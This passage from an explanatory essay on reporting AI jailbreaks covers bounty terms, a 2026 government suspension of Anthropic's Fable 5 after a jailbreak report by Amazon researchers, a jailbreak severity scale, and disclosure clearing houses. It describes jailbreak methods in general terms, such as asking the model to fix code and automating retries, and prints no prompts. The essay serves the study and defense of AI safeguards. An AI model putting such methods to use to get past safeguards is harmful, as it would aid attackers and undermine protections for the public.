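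Restrictive bounty terms can also lead people to publish jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately. When OpenAI advertised a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality agreement, and one person with relevant interests was reluctant to sign it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. A bounty therefore has to compete with both the attention researchers can get from publishing and the money criminals may offer.

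### The Fable 5 dispute

The best-known private jailbreak report led to a government order before Anthropic and US officials had agreed how serious the jailbreak was. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those employed by Anthropic. The directive also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the US had never before used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

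The order followed the report by Amazon's researchers, whose method was essentially to ask the model to fix code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that this justified recalling the model. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a demonstration and found it exposed a few minor, previously known flaws.

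Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, the jailbreak saved attackers almost no effort, because they could have used another model.

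The government's side is less well documented. CNAS writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and that these jailbreaks had apparently produced information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

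Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, so outside opinions matter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Their views support Anthropic's account of this jailbreak, but not any broader claim that Fable 5 was secure. CNAS notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

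The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Government pressure may have produced a fix within 18 days, but if weaker models could do the same work, the fix hindered ordinary programmers more than attackers.

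The episode may also make people less willing to report jailbreaks. Axios reports that the administration described the outside researcher Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat", and that security researchers wondered whether the government was creating unwritten rules for their work. A researcher who wants a quiet fix has less reason to send a report if it could get the model shut down or start a political fight.

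### What a severity score depends on

A shared severity scale might have narrowed the dispute. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria, add up the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each several times more serious than the one below. They can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it.

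| Criterion | What earns a high score | Effect of public material |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Speeding up even expert attackers | Falls as public tools improve |
| Breadth | Working on many kinds of attack | Little direct effect |
| Ease of weaponisation | Working within a try or two, with little skill | Rises with ready-made prompts and code |
| Discoverability | Being public or very easy to find | Reaches its maximum on publication |

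Discoverability depends directly on what people have published. Ease of weaponisation depends on it less directly, because assessors assume that the attacker already has the recipe and ask how much human effort remains. In the library example, a note describing a trick makes the trick easier to discover. A finished message, or a program that writes such messages, also makes the trick easier to use. A jailbreak that needs hundreds of retries is tedious by hand, but much less so with a public program that automates them.

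Capability gain, by contrast, can fall over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. If assessors give zero for capability gain, they stop there, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

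Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found would probably be rated CJS-0 for this reason, even though almost anyone could think of asking a model to fix code. The government seems to have believed the capability gain was larger. If the two sides had agreed on a scale, they could have focused on testing what other models could do without a jailbreak.

One weakness of the draft is that a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if others could easily find it. Barton-Cooper's private template, for example, used only public techniques, and someone else soon posted a similar jailbreak. A company could therefore lower a jailbreak's initial score by getting its finder to sign a confidentiality agreement, without making the method any harder to rediscover. CNAS proposes a "diffusion" criterion that measures how many people can obtain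 or reproduce the jailbreak. Because this criterion also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt, it is a better guide to what a release would change.

Software companies already have a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber notes that a CVSS base score doesn't show whether criminals are using a flaw or what the affected system controls. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using these scores to set federal patching deadlines. The same problem applies to jailbreaks, since the same jailbreak is much less dangerous on a customer service chatbot than on a model that can change a company's live systems.

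Resilient Cyber also objects to companies maintaining the scale that rates their own products. Since August, the work has moved closer to an industry standard, with Ferreira (2026) reporting in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. This could make companies' ratings more consistent, but developers would still have a large say in them. A common scale also doesn't provide a place for outsiders to send reports.

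### Would the proposed remedies work?

Fixing a jailbreak that works on several companies' models hinders attackers much more if every affected company does it, because attackers then have to search for a new one. If only one company fixes it, attackers can send the same prompt to another company's model.

Longpre and Appel describe proposals from the 2025 paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system's details, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and how often those steps work. Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. The standard report should help companies confirm jailbreaks sooner after receiving them, and the legal protection should bring in more reports. Neither would make an unwilling company write a fix. The legal promise should help attackers little, because they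 are already willing to break the companies' terms.

A central part of the 2025 plan was a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre describe FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of the first steps. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that each collects different information. Filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one that has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all, then prepares a report for the organisations the user selects.

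The time this saves researchers matters little if a company takes months to respond. The larger benefit is that companies might hear about jailbreaks that nobody would otherwise have reported to them. But when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the demo in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Reports could also go to incident databases, so researchers would need to check what those databases publish before sending them an unfixed jailbreak. A system that sends the full method to too many people could give attackers a working method to build on.

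Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* says members have since exchanged whole "jailbreak repositories". This could speed up fixes considerably, because a company could train its filter on an attack before anyone tried it on the company's model. Attackers would then find it harder to reuse a known jailbreak on another member's model.

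Only the Forum's members get this benefit, though. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, whose models are relatively easy to jailbreak, were not among them. Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. More than a year after the agreement, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was still vulnerable to universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's leaderboard test, unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Google may not have received the relevant examples, or it may have received them and not acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement, which would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

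Barton-Cooper and Gleave's more ambitious proposal is a permanent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check researchers' identities, grade their jailbreaks, notify all affected companies at once and set a deadline for publication. Participating companies would fund the rewards. The clearing house would also publish how long each company took to fix its models, giving slow companies a reason to speed up.

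Of the four remedies, this would probably do the most to make attacks harder, because it combines wide notification with a deadline. Its success would depend on companies joining, including those that now ignore reports. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, some unfixed, so a single theft could undo much of the benefit.

CNAS would give much of this work to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when it was safe to publish. Government testers could settle disputes like the one over Fable 5 more quickly and would be harder for companies to ignore. But researchers might be reluctant to send reports to a government that could suspend the model, and foreign developers might not cooperate.

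Whoever runs a clearing house would have to decide what to release at the deadline. Software researchers often publish the technical details, but a complete jailbreak could still work on a downloaded copy of a model or on one whose developer had missed the deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms while keeping the full prompts and harmful replies confidential. Companies would still face public pressure to fix their models, and attackers would have to reconstruct the prompt themselves.
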